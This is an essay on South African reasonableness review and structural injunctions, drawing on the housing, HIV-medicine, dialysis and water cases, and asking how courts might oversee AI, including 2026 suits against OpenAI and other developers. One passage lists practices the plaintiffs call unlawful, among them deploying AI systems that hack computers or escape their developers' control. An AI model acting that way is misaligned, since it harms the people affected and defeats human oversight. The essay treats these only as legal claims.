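# Reasonableness review and structural injunctions as a model for court oversight of AI deployment

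## What courts are being asked to oversee, and with what powers

Courts can use reasonableness review and structural injunctions to oversee large public programmes without running them. In reasonableness review, a court tests whether a programme is a defensible way to meet a legal duty, but leaves the choice among defensible programmes to the decision-maker. A structural injunction is a court order to reform an institution or programme over time, usually with a plan, reports and continued supervision. South African courts call it a structural interdict. The best-known uses of the reasonableness test come from South Africa's Constitutional Court, which found fault with the government's housing policy in *Grootboom* (2000) and with its limits on an HIV medicine in *Treatment Action Campaign* (2002).

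Judges face a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence. A judge may find that an AI system is harming people, or that a company released it without adequate safeguards. She cannot write the software and may be unable to tell which of several technical repairs would work, but she still has to decide what to order.

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction (an order that lasts while the case continues) against OpenAI. He wants the court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sought a broader order. They asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze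 new models*, 2026). In mid-November, Florida's motion was still pending and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting.

### Reviewing a decision without remaking it

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision-maker acted within the law. This differs from an appeal, in which a court can often replace a decision it thinks wrong with its own. The judge asks whether the official had the power to decide, followed a fair procedure and reached a result within the range the law allows. A decision that meets these tests stands even if the judge would have chosen differently. If it fails one, she normally sends the matter back for a fresh decision.

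This restraint follows from the separation of powers, the principle that the legislature makes the law, the executive carries it out and the courts interpret and apply it, with none taking over another's work. Legislators answer to voters for how they spend public money, and in most systems judges do not. Departments also employ specialists whom courts lack. For both reasons judges defer to officials, giving weight to their expertise and constitutional role. But enforcing the law against the executive is part of a court's work, and if judges turned away every technical dispute, officials could ignore their duties wherever the subject was difficult.

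South African law has several versions of the reasonableness test, some stricter than others. Section 33 of the Constitution gives everyone the right to administrative action that is "lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair". Parliament passed the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act in 2000 to give effect to that right. *The Remaking of South African Administrative Law* (Hoexter and Penfold, 2024) describes how legislators rejected a draft that would have let judges strike down disproportionate decisions. They instead wrote a narrower ground for decisions so unreasonable that no reasonable person could have made them. For uses of public power outside the Act, the Constitutional Court developed a separate principle of legality, which requires an official's act to be at least rationally linked to the purpose of the power.

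Officials have failed rationality tests, even though such tests can look weak. South Africa's president brought a medicines statute into force before the regulations and schedules it depended on were ready. The Constitutional Court found the decision irrational because the early start could only get in the way of the statute's purpose. The judges could see that the schedules were missing without knowing what they should contain. A challenge to an agency that switched on an automated system before finishing its safety checks could take the same form.

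In later cases the courts required the steps leading to a decision to be rational, as well as the decision itself. Hoexter and Penfold describe a presidential appointment that failed because the president had ignored strong evidence of the candidate's dishonesty. They also describe a 2013 judgment in which the Supreme Court of Appeal required the body that recommends judges to give reasons for passing over well-qualified candidates, because the court thought nobody could test whether the decision was rational without them. These rules suit technical subjects fairly well. A judge doesn't need to be able to design a better software test to establish that a minister never read the test results, or cannot explain why he disregarded them. The rules are less useful when the minister has read everything and the experts disagree.

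### The orders a court can make

After a court finds that someone broke the law, it still has to decide on a remedy. The main ones differ in how much they require of the losing party and how much the judge needs to know to write them.

- Declaration: a declaratory order states what the law requires, or that someone has broken it, without commanding a particular act.
- Invalidation: the court strips a law or decision of legal effect, and the decision-maker may then decide again.
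- Prohibition: the court forbids an act, such as selling a product to children or using a system to stop benefits.
- Mandatory order: the court commands an act, such as restoring a payment or producing a plan. A structural injunction is a mandatory order that extends over time, usually with supervision.
- Damages: the losing party pays money for the harm it caused.
- Contempt of court: disobedience of an order, which a court can punish with fines or imprisonment. It is the sanction behind the other orders and gives the claimant nothing directly.

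A judge with no engineering knowledge can easily prohibit the use of a system, because she does not need to know how it works. But a prohibition may also be the most drastic choice, because people who benefit from the system lose it too. A mandatory order to repair the system can preserve the benefit, but someone has to define what counts as repaired. The judge can name a result and leave the method to the defendant. She cannot be too vague about the result, though, because courts are reluctant to punish a defendant for contempt of an unclear order. Much of the difficulty in overseeing complex organisations comes from this conflict between leaving room for their expertise and writing an order that a court can enforce.

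Florida's requests range widely between these extremes. Stan reports that the state wants minors in Florida kept off ChatGPT and wants OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards. These requests would limit who may use the product and what data the company may collect. The attorney general also objects to the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of first-person language, and wants it to stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. A judge who restricted first-person language would be helping to design the product. The request for independent guardrails would let OpenAI choose how to build its models, but somebody would have to decide which guardrails are adequate and who is independent enough to judge them.

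### Four sections of South Africa's Constitution

The housing and medicine cases depended on the wording of two sections of the Constitution of South Africa (1996). Section 26 gives everyone the right to have access to adequate housing and requires the state to take "reasonable legislative and other measures, within its available resources" to realise that right progressively. Section 27 repeats the formula for health care services (including reproductive health care), sufficient food and water, and social security.

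In this formula, "progressive" realisation means that the state may take time, and the reference to resources means that a judge cannot demand what the country cannot afford. The state must still have a reasonable programme, which a court can examine. Other parts of the two sections are fixed rules. No one may refuse a person emergency medical treatment, or evict people from their home without a court order made after considering all the relevant circumstances. A judge can apply these rules to a single patient or family, but to decide whether the state has taken reasonable measures, she must look at policy for the whole population.

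Sections 38 and 172 of South Africa's Constitution cover who can go to court and what remedies are available. Section 38 allows people to sue over an actual or threatened infringement of the Bill of Rights, on their own behalf, for a group or in the public interest. The court may grant "appropriate relief", including a declaration of rights. The right to sue over a threat is relevant to AI because a claimant may want a court to act before any injury occurs.

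Under section 172, a court that finds a law or official conduct inconsistent with the Constitution must declare it invalid to the extent of the inconsistency. The court may then make any order that is "just and equitable", including one that suspends the declaration for a period, and on conditions, so that the responsible authority can correct the defect. Suspension gives a judge an option between tolerating an unlawful system and shutting it down. If a benefits agency pays millions of people through defective software, for example, the court can hold the arrangement unlawful, keep the payments going and give the agency a deadline to fix it.

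The constitution's wording is a large part of why South Africa supplies the leading cases. The drafters wrote a reasonableness standard for social programmes into the text, alongside broad powers to grant remedies, so judges did not have to infer the standard from general principles. History also played a part. Hoexter and Penfold note that under apartheid, a sovereign whites-only Parliament and a judiciary inclined to favour the executive greatly weakened judicial review. The constitutional change of 1994 put the courts on a new footing. American courts have used structural injunctions for longer, going back to school desegregation, but the United States Constitution contains no right to housing or health care against which a judge could measure a national programme.

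Sections 26 and 27 of the South African Constitution place the duty to take reasonable measures on "the state". The Bill of Rights can also bind private persons and companies if the right is of a kind that can apply to them, but a company has no general constitutional duty to run a reasonable programme for the public. A judge in Florida or California has no equivalent clause to apply. To use the South African method in an AI dispute, a court must therefore first find a legal duty, and the source of that duty varies with the decision in question.

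### Three kinds of AI decision

A public body may use an automated decision system, which is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people, with or without machine learning. Typically, a welfare office relies on a program to flag fraud or set the size of a benefit, and courts have already ruled on welfare algorithms. The office owes its duty to the people whose claims it decides. In South Africa, it must treat them lawfully, reasonably and fairly, and give written reasons to anyone whose rights the decision has adversely affected, which will be difficult for an official who can report only the program's output.

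Buying the software from a contractor does not obviously remove the duty. According to Hoexter and Penfold, the 2000 Act's definition of administrative action includes decisions by "an organ of state or another person" exercising a public power or performing a public function. The decision must also adversely affect rights and have a direct, external legal effect, among other conditions. A refusal of benefits easily fits this definition. An internal risk score that an official may or may not act on fits it less well, and an agency could argue that the score is not a decision.

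A company that deploys a product is in a different legal position. Under negligence, product liability and consumer protection law, it owes duties to its customers and, in some circumstances, to other people whom the product might foreseeably injure. Florida's original suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, is of this type. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state brought ten counts against five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman, and seeks damages, an injunction, the surrender of gains and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026) reports that the state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by releasing it "without proper safeguards". A public nuisance is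 an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety.

Negligence law also has a standard of reasonable care, but a court in a negligence case usually looks back at an injury and asks whether more care would have prevented it. In reasonableness review, the court examines a whole programme, including the people it leaves out. When the defendant is a company, there is still an argument for deferring to its expertise, since it may know far more than the judge about its product, but there is no argument from democratic authority, since nobody elected its managers to balance public interests. The remedy can still raise a separation-of-powers concern if one judge's order begins to resemble a safety code for an industry. OpenAI's spokesman made a related point in reply to Florida, telling Walker and Lotz that the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire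 AI industry — not just one company".

Decisions about whether a frontier model is safe to release raise the hardest questions of duty. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the people at risk from a bad release may have no connection with them. ABC News reported that Congress had stopped short of regulating the technology. The nonprofits in San Francisco therefore rely on general law: California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices, and public nuisance. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

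- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers
- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control

Unlike hacking, developing general intelligence is not a familiar legal wrong with identifiable victims. To challenge it, the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that a broad business statute creates a duty to the public at large. They must also show that they have standing to sue. According to ABC News, they argue that they do because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threatened harms.

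The plaintiffs draw much of their evidence from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimating a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Statements like these could help a judge find that the risk is serious without estimating it herself, but they would not help her decide which precautions are enough.

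Florida's suit against OpenAI concerned its product until September, when the state filed a motion to restrict models that the company has yet to build. Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards and "alignment improvements" in place. That pause is voluntary, so OpenAI judges when those conditions are met, but the order Florida wants would give at least part of that judgement to someone outside the company.

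A government agency can also be the decision-maker, if it has the power to approve or block a release. The agency then has the same kind of public-law duties as a welfare office. It must stay within its powers, treat the developer fairly and act rationally for the purpose the legislature gave it. A developer could seek judicial review if it thinks the agency blocked a safe model. Residents might do the same if they think the agency approved a dangerous one, although in many countries they would first have to show that the decision affects them more than it affects everyone else.

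## Reasonableness: what the court tested in the housing case

The dispute that the Constitutional Court of South Africa decided in *Government of the Republic of South Africa versus Grootboom and Others* (2000) began in Wallacedene, an informal settlement on the eastern edge of metropolitan Cape Town. The residents lived in shacks without water, sewers or refuse collection, and only one shack in twenty had electricity. A quarter of the households had no income. Irene Grootboom shared a shack with her own family and her sister's. Many residents had applied for subsidised housing, and some had spent seven years on the municipality's waiting list without learning when they would get a house.

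In late September 1998, Grootboom and others began moving onto vacant private land earmarked for low-cost housing. The owner went to court, and a magistrate authorised the sheriff to evict them on 19 May 1999. The magistrate also told the parties and the municipality to look for other land through mediation, which never took place. The municipality paid for the eviction, which came a day early, at the start of the wet Cape winter. Those carrying it out bulldozed and burnt the shacks, and many residents who were away lost their belongings. The families could not return to their old plots because others had moved in, so they put up plastic sheeting on the Wallacedene sports field. The rains began within a week.

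The families applied to the High Court for temporary shelter, relying on the right of access to adequate housing in section 26 of the Constitution and every child's right to shelter in section 28. The court rejected the housing claim because it thought the government was doing what it reasonably could with a huge shortage and a tight budget. But it held that the children's right to shelter did not depend on the budget, and ordered the authorities to house them with their parents.

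On appeal, the Constitutional Court disagreed on both points. It reasoned that if parents could claim shelter through their children, people without young children would have no such claim, however old or disabled they were. Justice Zak Yacoob, writing for a unanimous court, warned that children could become "stepping stones to housing for their parents". The outcome therefore depended on whether the state's housing programme was reasonable.

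### Why a large building programme failed

In 1994 the new government inherited thirteen housing funds, seven ministries and departments, and more than twenty subsidy systems. It replaced them with a single policy and a subsidy for low-income people of any race. The national Housing Act divided the work between national, provincial and local government. Yacoob called the results "a major achievement" and did not criticize the medium- and long-term goals.

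The problem was the Act's definition of housing development, which covered permanent homes with secure tenure, privacy, protection from the weather, drinkable water, sanitation and a domestic energy supply. The national programme provided nothing simpler, such as a marked plot or a waterproof shelter, for a family that had lost its home to a flood, a fire or an eviction. The government's lawyers defended this gap by arguing that temporary relief would detract from building proper, integrated housing.

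Yacoob looked at how long people would have to wait for a house. Builders completed about 22,000 houses a year in the Western Cape, while demand grew by 20,000 families a year, so the backlog could shrink by only 2,000 a year. At that rate, the shortage in the Cape metropolitan area, about 206,000 homes, would have taken roughly a century to clear. Yacoob accepted that a programme without emergency relief might have been reasonable if most people could have expected an affordable house fairly soon. They could not, so the state was leaving desperate people without help indefinitely. The neglect also harmed the long-term plan, because people with nowhere to live occupied land that the state needed for housing.

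The Court could reach this conclusion without devising its own housing policy. The figures on the growth of the shacks came from a study that the metropolitan council had commissioned. In June 1999, after the eviction, the council had also drafted a programme to release land quickly to families in crisis and add services later. Yacoob found that this programme, on paper, met the state's duty to people in the Wallacedene families' position, and he used it as an example of what the national programme lacked. He held that the national government had to spend a reasonable part of its housing budget on such relief, but left it to decide the amount.

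### The criteria

Most of the test appears in paragraphs 39 to 46 of the judgment, where Yacoob describes a reasonable housing programme:

1. It is comprehensive and coordinated, and national, provincial and local government plan it in consultation with each other (paragraph 40).
2. It clearly allocates responsibilities and tasks among them (paragraph 39).
3. It has the money and staff it needs (paragraph 39), although the state need not do more than its available resources permit (paragraph 46).
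4. It is balanced and flexible (paragraph 43).
5. It provides for housing crises and for short-, medium- and long-term needs (paragraph 43).
6. It does not exclude a significant segment of society (paragraph 43) or ignore the people whose needs are most urgent, even if the overall figures are improving (paragraph 44).
7. Officials carry it out reasonably, since a good plan on paper is not enough (paragraph 42).
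8. The government reviews it continuously, because conditions change (paragraph 43).

In paragraph 41, Yacoob also limited the inquiry. A court will not ask "whether other more desirable or favourable measures could have been adopted", or whether the state could have spent its money better. Many different programmes could pass the test.

Some of these criteria are much easier to apply than others. A judge can usually tell from a department's documents whether anyone is responsible for emergency shelter, whether there is money for it and whether the plan leaves out a group of people. Deciding whether a programme is "balanced" is harder. In Grootboom, both sides agreed that the national programme had no provision for people in desperate need, so the Court only had to decide whether the omission was reasonable.

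A benefits agency could leave a similar gap if it introduced an automated decision system with no procedure for claimants whose records the software cannot read. Under paragraph 44, showing that the system makes very few mistakes on average would not necessarily be enough if those mistakes leave the poorest claimants without money for food.

### One waiting list under five standards

Courts use the word "reasonable" in several other tests, which can produce different results on the same facts. Suppose a city spends its whole housing budget on permanent homes and allocates them strictly in order of application. Several hundred families living in shacks on a flood plain will wait about fifteen years for a house, and the city offers them nothing in the meantime.

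The city would probably pass a rationality test, which requires only that a policy be rationally linked to a legitimate purpose. Building permanent homes helps house people, and allocating them by date prevents favouritism. The policy does not have to serve its purpose especially well or treat the families on the flood plain generously.

Under the English *Wednesbury* standard, named after a 1948 case about a council's restrictions on Sunday cinema, a judge will overturn a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. The narrow ground in South Africa's 2000 administrative justice statute uses similar language. Some reasonable councils would put all their money into permanent homes, so the waiting list would probably pass this test. The families would have a better case if they could show that officials had never considered the flood risk, because English courts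 also intervene when an authority ignores something it had to take into account.

Proportionality is more demanding than reasonableness. Courts mainly use it when the state has interfered with a right, and they ask whether the interference serves a good enough purpose, whether a less harmful measure would serve it as well, and whether the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. The families could argue that the city would house almost as many people if it also prepared some plots on higher ground. This argument could win under proportionality, but in Grootboom the Court said it would not look for better policies. Proportionality is also awkward to apply when the complaint is that the state has done too little, because the state could nearly always have done more.

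A family would normally sue in negligence after a flood. It would have to show that the city owed it a duty of care, that a reasonable body in the city's position would have taken some precaution, and that the failure to take it caused the family's loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the second step as a formula: a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a drainage ditch would cost R50,000 and prevent a one-in-ten chance of R1 million in damage. The expected loss is R100,000, so the city should have dug the ditch. But many courts are reluctant to find that a public body owes a duty of care over how it spends its budget. Even if the family won, it would receive compensation, and the city could leave the waiting list unchanged.

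Under the Grootboom test, the city would probably lose, because it has left a significant group in urgent need without help for many years. The city could choose temporary plots, rent support, flood shelters or another remedy, and the judge would not have to decide which is best. She would still have to decide whether the city's choice was adequate, which may be harder than finding that it had done nothing.

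### Dialysis, welfare grants and water

The result in *Grootboom* is easy to defend because the state had overlooked a large group entirely. Three other cases were less straightforward. The earliest was *Soobramoney v. Minister of Health* (1997), decided by the Constitutional Court of South Africa. The claimant, Thiagraj Soobramoney, was an unemployed 41-year-old man with chronic kidney failure. Dialysis would have prolonged his life, but he could no longer afford private treatment. Addington Hospital in Durban had 20 dialysis machines, enough for about 60 patients, and was using them to treat 85.

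The hospital automatically accepted patients with acute kidney failure that dialysis could cure. It accepted patients with chronic failure only if they were eligible for a transplant, and about 30 percent of chronic patients met its guidelines. Soobramoney did not meet them because he also had heart disease and disease of the blood vessels in the brain.

Soobramoney relied on the rule that no one may be refused emergency medical treatment. The Court held that the rule covered sudden emergencies, not continuing treatment for an incurable condition. His claim therefore fell under the general right to health care, which depends on available resources. Treating one chronic patient twice a week cost about R60,000 a year, and if the hospital treated him, it would have to treat everyone in his position. He suggested longer opening hours, with overtime for nurses, but the judges replied that this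 would cost more and strain the worn machines further. They said a court should be "slow to interfere with rational decisions taken in good faith" by political and medical authorities.

This sounds more like a rationality test than the Grootboom standard does. ESCR-Net, a network of human rights organisations, says in its case summary *Government of the Republic of South Africa. & Ors v Grootboom* that the housing ruling modified the earlier standard. Soobramoney's need was at least as urgent as that of the families on the sports field, so urgency alone cannot explain why he lost. The hospital had considered patients like him, and its written guidelines gave the machines to people who were likely to benefit more. If it had admitted everyone with chronic kidney failure, the programme would have collapsed. Soobramoney also never argued that the guidelines were unreasonable or that the hospital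 had applied them unfairly, so the judges had little reason to examine them closely. Justice Albie Sachs added that a hospital with no principled criteria could be more open to challenge than one with them.

The state had a weaker case for rationing in *Khosa and Others v Minister of Social Development*, which the Constitutional Court of South Africa decided in 2004. The claimants were poor Mozambicans who were permanent residents of South Africa, and the law reserved several welfare grants for citizens. The court postponed the first hearing because it had too little information, and it ordered the minister to pay the wasted costs.

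The government's figures did not help it much. A treasury official estimated that including permanent residents would cost between R243 million and R672 million a year, but the government did not know how many of them would qualify. It was already spending R26.2 billion a year on grants and expected that annual figure to rise by R18.4 billion within three years. It had also conceded that it could not refuse child grants because a parent was foreign. The Court calculated that the disputed grants would add less than 2 percent to current spending, even on the higher estimate.

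The government argued that the exclusion encouraged immigrants to support themselves. The majority of the Constitutional Court, in a judgment by Justice Yvonne Mokgoro, was prepared to assume that this was rational, but held that reasonableness is "a higher standard than rationality". It considered that the Constitution gives the right to social security to "everyone", that the exclusion was complete and that it forced poor people to depend on relatives and neighbours. The majority also found that the exclusion discriminated unfairly against permanent residents, though it said that excluding visitors or people in the country illegally might have been reasonable because their ties to South Africa were weaker. Justice Sandile Ngcobo dissented.

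Five years later, in *Lindiwe Mazibuko vs City of Johannesburg* (2009), the Constitutional Court of South Africa considered a water policy that covered everyone but gave some people much less than others. Johannesburg supplied each household connection with 6,000 litres of free water a month. In Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, it had installed prepaid meters that cut off the supply when the free water ran out unless the household bought more. Residents wanted 50 litres per person per day.

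The allowance comes to about 200 litres a day. An average household of 3.2 people received just over 60 litres per person, and a household of four received 50. But in Phiri several families often shared one connection. Lindiwe Mazibuko lived on a property with 20 people, which left each of them 10 litres.

The city replied that people moved too often for it to track how many lived on each property. If it raised the allowance for everyone, much of the extra water would go to small households. It also charged heavy users more, so wealthier residents helped pay for the free water. The Court accepted all these explanations. It also upheld a scheme that let poor households register for extra water, although only 118,000 had registered out of at least 500,000 that appeared to qualify.

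The city's repeated changes to the policy were important to the result. Five months after the residents sued, the city approved another 4,000 litres a month for registered households. Justice Kate O'Regan wrote that if the city had never revised its original policy, the Court might well have found that policy inflexible and therefore unreasonable. In her view, it did not matter whether the lawsuit had prompted the changes, because one purpose of such cases is to make officials account for their decisions. They must disclose what they investigated, which alternatives they considered and why they chose the policy.

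Mazibuko also shows a weakness in the approach. A conscientious authority with good records can win even when its policy leaves some poor people with very little. The Court never decided whether 10 litres a day was enough for a person to live on.

### The argument for a minimum core

A minimum core would require the Court to answer that question. The idea comes from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the international covenant on these rights. In 1990 the committee stated that every country must meet a minimum essential level of each right. If many people in a country lack basic shelter, the committee presumes that the state is in breach unless it shows that it has made every effort to use its available resources to meet those basic needs first.

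The South African Human Rights Commission and a university law centre asked the Court to adopt a minimum core in Grootboom. Yacoob declined, writing that people had different needs. Some needed land, others land and a house, and others financial help. The committee had developed its standard over years of reading reports from governments, and the Court had no comparable information. He accepted that in a later case, with enough evidence, a minimum core might help a court decide whether a programme was reasonable.

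David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar, has been a leading critic of this position. In *Poverty and Fundamental Rights* (2007) and earlier articles, he argued that a court cannot judge whether a programme is a reasonable way to realise a right until it has decided what that right requires. Otherwise, judges have no principled basis for saying that one programme does enough and another does not. Bilchitz would give priority to people's most urgent needs, starting with what they need to survive, and would require a strong justification from a state that failed to meet them. In *Editor's Note*, his introduction to a 2014 volume of essays, Woolman wrote that Bilchitz had been arguing for a minimum core for well over a decade.

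Critics also object that claimants can win and still receive nothing definite. Mbazira, in *Grootboom* (2011), calls this the biggest criticism of the housing case and the social rights cases that immediately followed. Irene Grootboom's death in a shack in 2008 drew public attention to the problem. Mbazira connects it to the difference between corrective justice, in which a court tries to put right the wrong done to the person who sued, and distributive justice, in which it considers everyone in the same position. South African judges have generally preferred the distributive approach in social rights cases.

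The judges had this preference in Grootboom because ordering special help for the claimants would have put them ahead of their former neighbours. Thousands of people in Wallacedene were living in equally bad conditions and had not moved onto private land. A minimum core would avoid this unfairness by giving everyone the same claim, but the state would then have to meet all the claims at once.

In Mazibuko, O'Regan gave further reasons for refusing to set a minimum. The Constitution requires the state to take reasonable measures over time, so it does not give each person an immediate claim to a fixed amount. People's needs also vary with their circumstances, and a number could become out of date. She thought elected governments were better placed to choose the targets because they could investigate social conditions and voters could hold them responsible.

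The history of the case gives some support to her caution. The High Court set the amount at 50 litres of water per person per day, the Supreme Court of Appeal set it at 42, and the experts gave several other answers. This disagreement does not show that a court can never recognise an amount that is plainly too low, because experts who disagree about whether people need 42 or 50 litres may still agree that 10 is not enough.

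Cass Sunstein, an American constitutional lawyer, welcomed Grootboom because the Court had made the government pay attention to neglected needs without taking over its budget. He compared the approach to administrative law, in which judges expect agencies to set sensible priorities and explain them. Sandra Liebenberg, a South African scholar of social rights, has argued for a middle position, in which courts would review reasonableness more strictly. They would say more about the purpose of each right and demand a stronger justification when people lack basic necessities. This would meet part of Bilchitz's objection, although claimants would still not know in advance exactly what they could demand.

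A court can also use a minimum that someone else has set. South Africa's water minister had already set a basic supply by regulation, at 25 litres per person per day or 6,000 litres per household per month. O'Regan said that the national government should set such targets clearly, so that citizens can hold it to them and challenge them in court if they are unreasonable. An AI regulator could likewise set a maximum error rate for a benefits system or require certain tests before a model's release. A judge could then enforce the standard, or ask whether the regulator had a reasonable basis for it, without having to set the standard herself.

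International law now contains a reasonableness test as well. In 2008 the UN adopted an Optional Protocol to the covenant, which lets people complain to the committee about states that have joined the protocol. According to the UN Human Rights Council's record of the negotiations, some governments wanted the text to include a reasonableness criterion and to give states wide discretion over policy. Several other governments and campaign groups opposed including both.

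The final wording of article 8(4) of the United Nations' *ICESCR OP* is close to Grootboom. It requires the committee to consider "the reasonableness of the steps taken" by the state and to bear in mind that the state may choose from "a range of possible policy measures". The committee that developed the minimum core must therefore also assess reasonableness when it decides complaints under the protocol.

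## Judging technical evidence: the HIV medicine case

Most of the facts in the housing and water cases were ones a layperson could follow, such as how many houses builders completed each year. In *Treatment Action Campaign* (2002), the South African government defended its policy with medical arguments about a drug called nevirapine. Many lawyers and scholars think judges should keep out of such disputes, and an AI developer's lawyers could make nearly the same argument about a model. Set out in steps, this competence objection is:

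1. Running a complex programme takes technical knowledge that judges do not have.
2. Many of the decisions are polycentric, which means that their parts are so linked that deciding one changes the others.
3. A court hears one dispute between two parties, so it does not see everyone its order will affect.
4. Mistakes are costly and hard to undo.
5. Courts should therefore leave these decisions to officials.

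### The argument for staying out

Judges are generalists, so in a drug case they learn the pharmacology from experts whom each side has chosen because they support its case. In South Africa, cases like the one about nevirapine usually proceed on written statements, so the judge doesn't see lawyers cross-examine the experts.

A judge needs less technical knowledge to review a policy than to write one, because she is testing the reasons officials give for it. She may notice that a study does not support the claim an official bases on it, or that a department treats a product as safe in one hospital and dangerous in another. This argument is weaker when both sides have good evidence and the judge has to decide which risk matters more.

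The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the idea of a polycentric problem influential in law. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) gave the example of a collector who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that received the Renoir might care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellows, so nobody could sensibly allocate one picture without considering the rest. He also imagined a court that set prices. If it raised the price of aluminium, it would change demand for many kinds of steel, plastic and wood, and each of those changes would have further effects.

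Fuller thought courts are distinctive because the people affected can take part by presenting evidence and arguments. This concerned him more than the number of people affected. A three-cent rise in the price of aluminium might affect different people from a four-cent rise, so a judge setting the price could not know whom to hear until she had chosen it. Fuller thought managers or negotiated agreements could handle such problems better.

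Fuller also conceded that almost every case has polycentric elements. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a crossing where someone was hurt. If the other crossings are similar, the railway may have to build underpasses along the whole line, and construction accidents could kill more people than the underpasses save. Courts still decide negligence cases. Fuller considered polycentricity a matter of degree, so his argument supports more caution as a problem becomes more polycentric. Judges can sometimes make a problem less polycentric by deciding a narrower question.

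In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation*, the American law professor Abram Chayes (1976) argued that the traditional model of a lawsuit was already out of date. In that model, two parties argue about past events, the loser usually pays money and the court's involvement ends. Chayes contrasted it with lawsuits in the federal courts over schools, prisons and employment discrimination, which involved many parties, who could change during the case. Judges in these cases brought in outside experts, encouraged negotiation and supervised orders that affected people who had never come to court.

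Chayes thought courts might have some advantages in gathering information. Opposing parties have strong incentives to find evidence and expose each other's mistakes, and the judge can appoint her own experts. Information need not pass through a bureaucracy with its own preconceptions. A court must also answer a complaint that an agency or a legislature could ignore.

He acknowledged weaknesses in his case, calling his hypotheses preliminary and his evidence impressionistic. He doubted whether a judge without specialist training could make the predictions these cases require, and he conceded that she has little basis for comparing the claimants' needs with other claims on public money. Results in school desegregation were mixed, and he thought some court-led reforms of state institutions might turn out to be failures.

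A judge who orders hospitals to use a harmful drug could injure thousands of patients, and an appeal may take months. Officials can usually change a policy faster. But they also make mistakes, including by waiting too long, and those mistakes stand if the court refuses to hear the case. The harm that mistakes can cause is therefore a reason for courts to compare the danger of acting with the danger of delay, and to favour orders that officials can revise when the evidence changes.

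The four premises, if true, give a judge good reasons not to design a health programme. To establish that she should not examine one at all, the objector would also have to show that she cannot recognise a bad reason.

### A drug at eighteen sites

About 24 percent of pregnant women in South Africa were HIV-positive, and some 70,000 children a year caught the virus from their mothers, according to Judge Botha's High Court judgment in the nevirapine case. Nevirapine could reduce the risk of infection at birth. The mother took one tablet during labour, and the baby received a few drops within 72 hours. In July 2000 the manufacturer offered the drug to the government free for five years.

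The government chose nevirapine for its national programme but limited it to two research and training sites in each province. These 18 sites, with their satellite clinics, would serve about a tenth of public-sector births. The government planned to study them for two years. During that time, doctors elsewhere in the public sector could not give the drug to women in labour, although private doctors could. Botha's judgment includes the account of a nurse in Vereeniging who counselled HIV-positive women and then had to refer them to a hospital 60 kilometres away.

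The Treatment Action Campaign, an activist group, sued in August 2001 with a paediatrician and a children's rights organisation. They won in the High Court that December. The government appealed to the Constitutional Court of South Africa, which decided *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (No 2)* (2002) unanimously, in a judgment given in the name of the whole Court.

The judges received statements from specialists in paediatrics, pharmacology, epidemiology, economics and statistics, but they concluded that most of the disagreement was irrelevant (paragraphs 6 and 21). They asked whether the government could reasonably withhold nevirapine from public hospitals that already offered testing and counselling, when a doctor thought a patient should have it (paragraph 50). They left aside whether the country could afford the full package of care available at the pilot sites, which included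 formula milk, vitamins, antibiotics and monitoring. Narrowing the question in this way excluded most of the choices that made the problem polycentric.

### The government's four reasons

The government first doubted that nevirapine would be effective without the full package, because a baby who escaped infection at birth could still catch HIV from breast milk. Dr Ayanda Ntsaluba, the head of the national health department, said that infection through breast milk "negates all the gains" of the drug. The judges found that the data he relied on did not support this claim (paragraph 58). Some breastfed babies became infected later, but others did not. For example, if the drug protected ten babies at birth and three later caught HIV from breast milk, seven would still have benefited.

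Officials also feared that a single dose would produce strains of HIV that resisted nevirapine and related drugs. The Court accepted that this could happen but thought the resistance would probably be temporary. It considered the risk "well worth running", because an infected child had little chance of survival and would suffer terribly (paragraph 59).

Here the judges came closest to making a medical decision themselves, and later research showed that resistance, which they had treated as a small risk, was a more serious problem for mothers than they had thought. Lockman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Antiretroviral Therapy after a Single, Peripartum Dose of Nevirapine*, followed women in Botswana who later began treatment with a drug combination that included nevirapine. Among women who started within six months of giving birth, treatment failed in about 42 percent of those who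 had taken the single dose and in none of those who had taken a placebo. Among women who started later, the failure rates were about 12 and 8 percent, a difference that could easily have been chance. Doctors could reduce the danger by waiting or by choosing other drugs, so the finding does not undermine the Court's conclusion.

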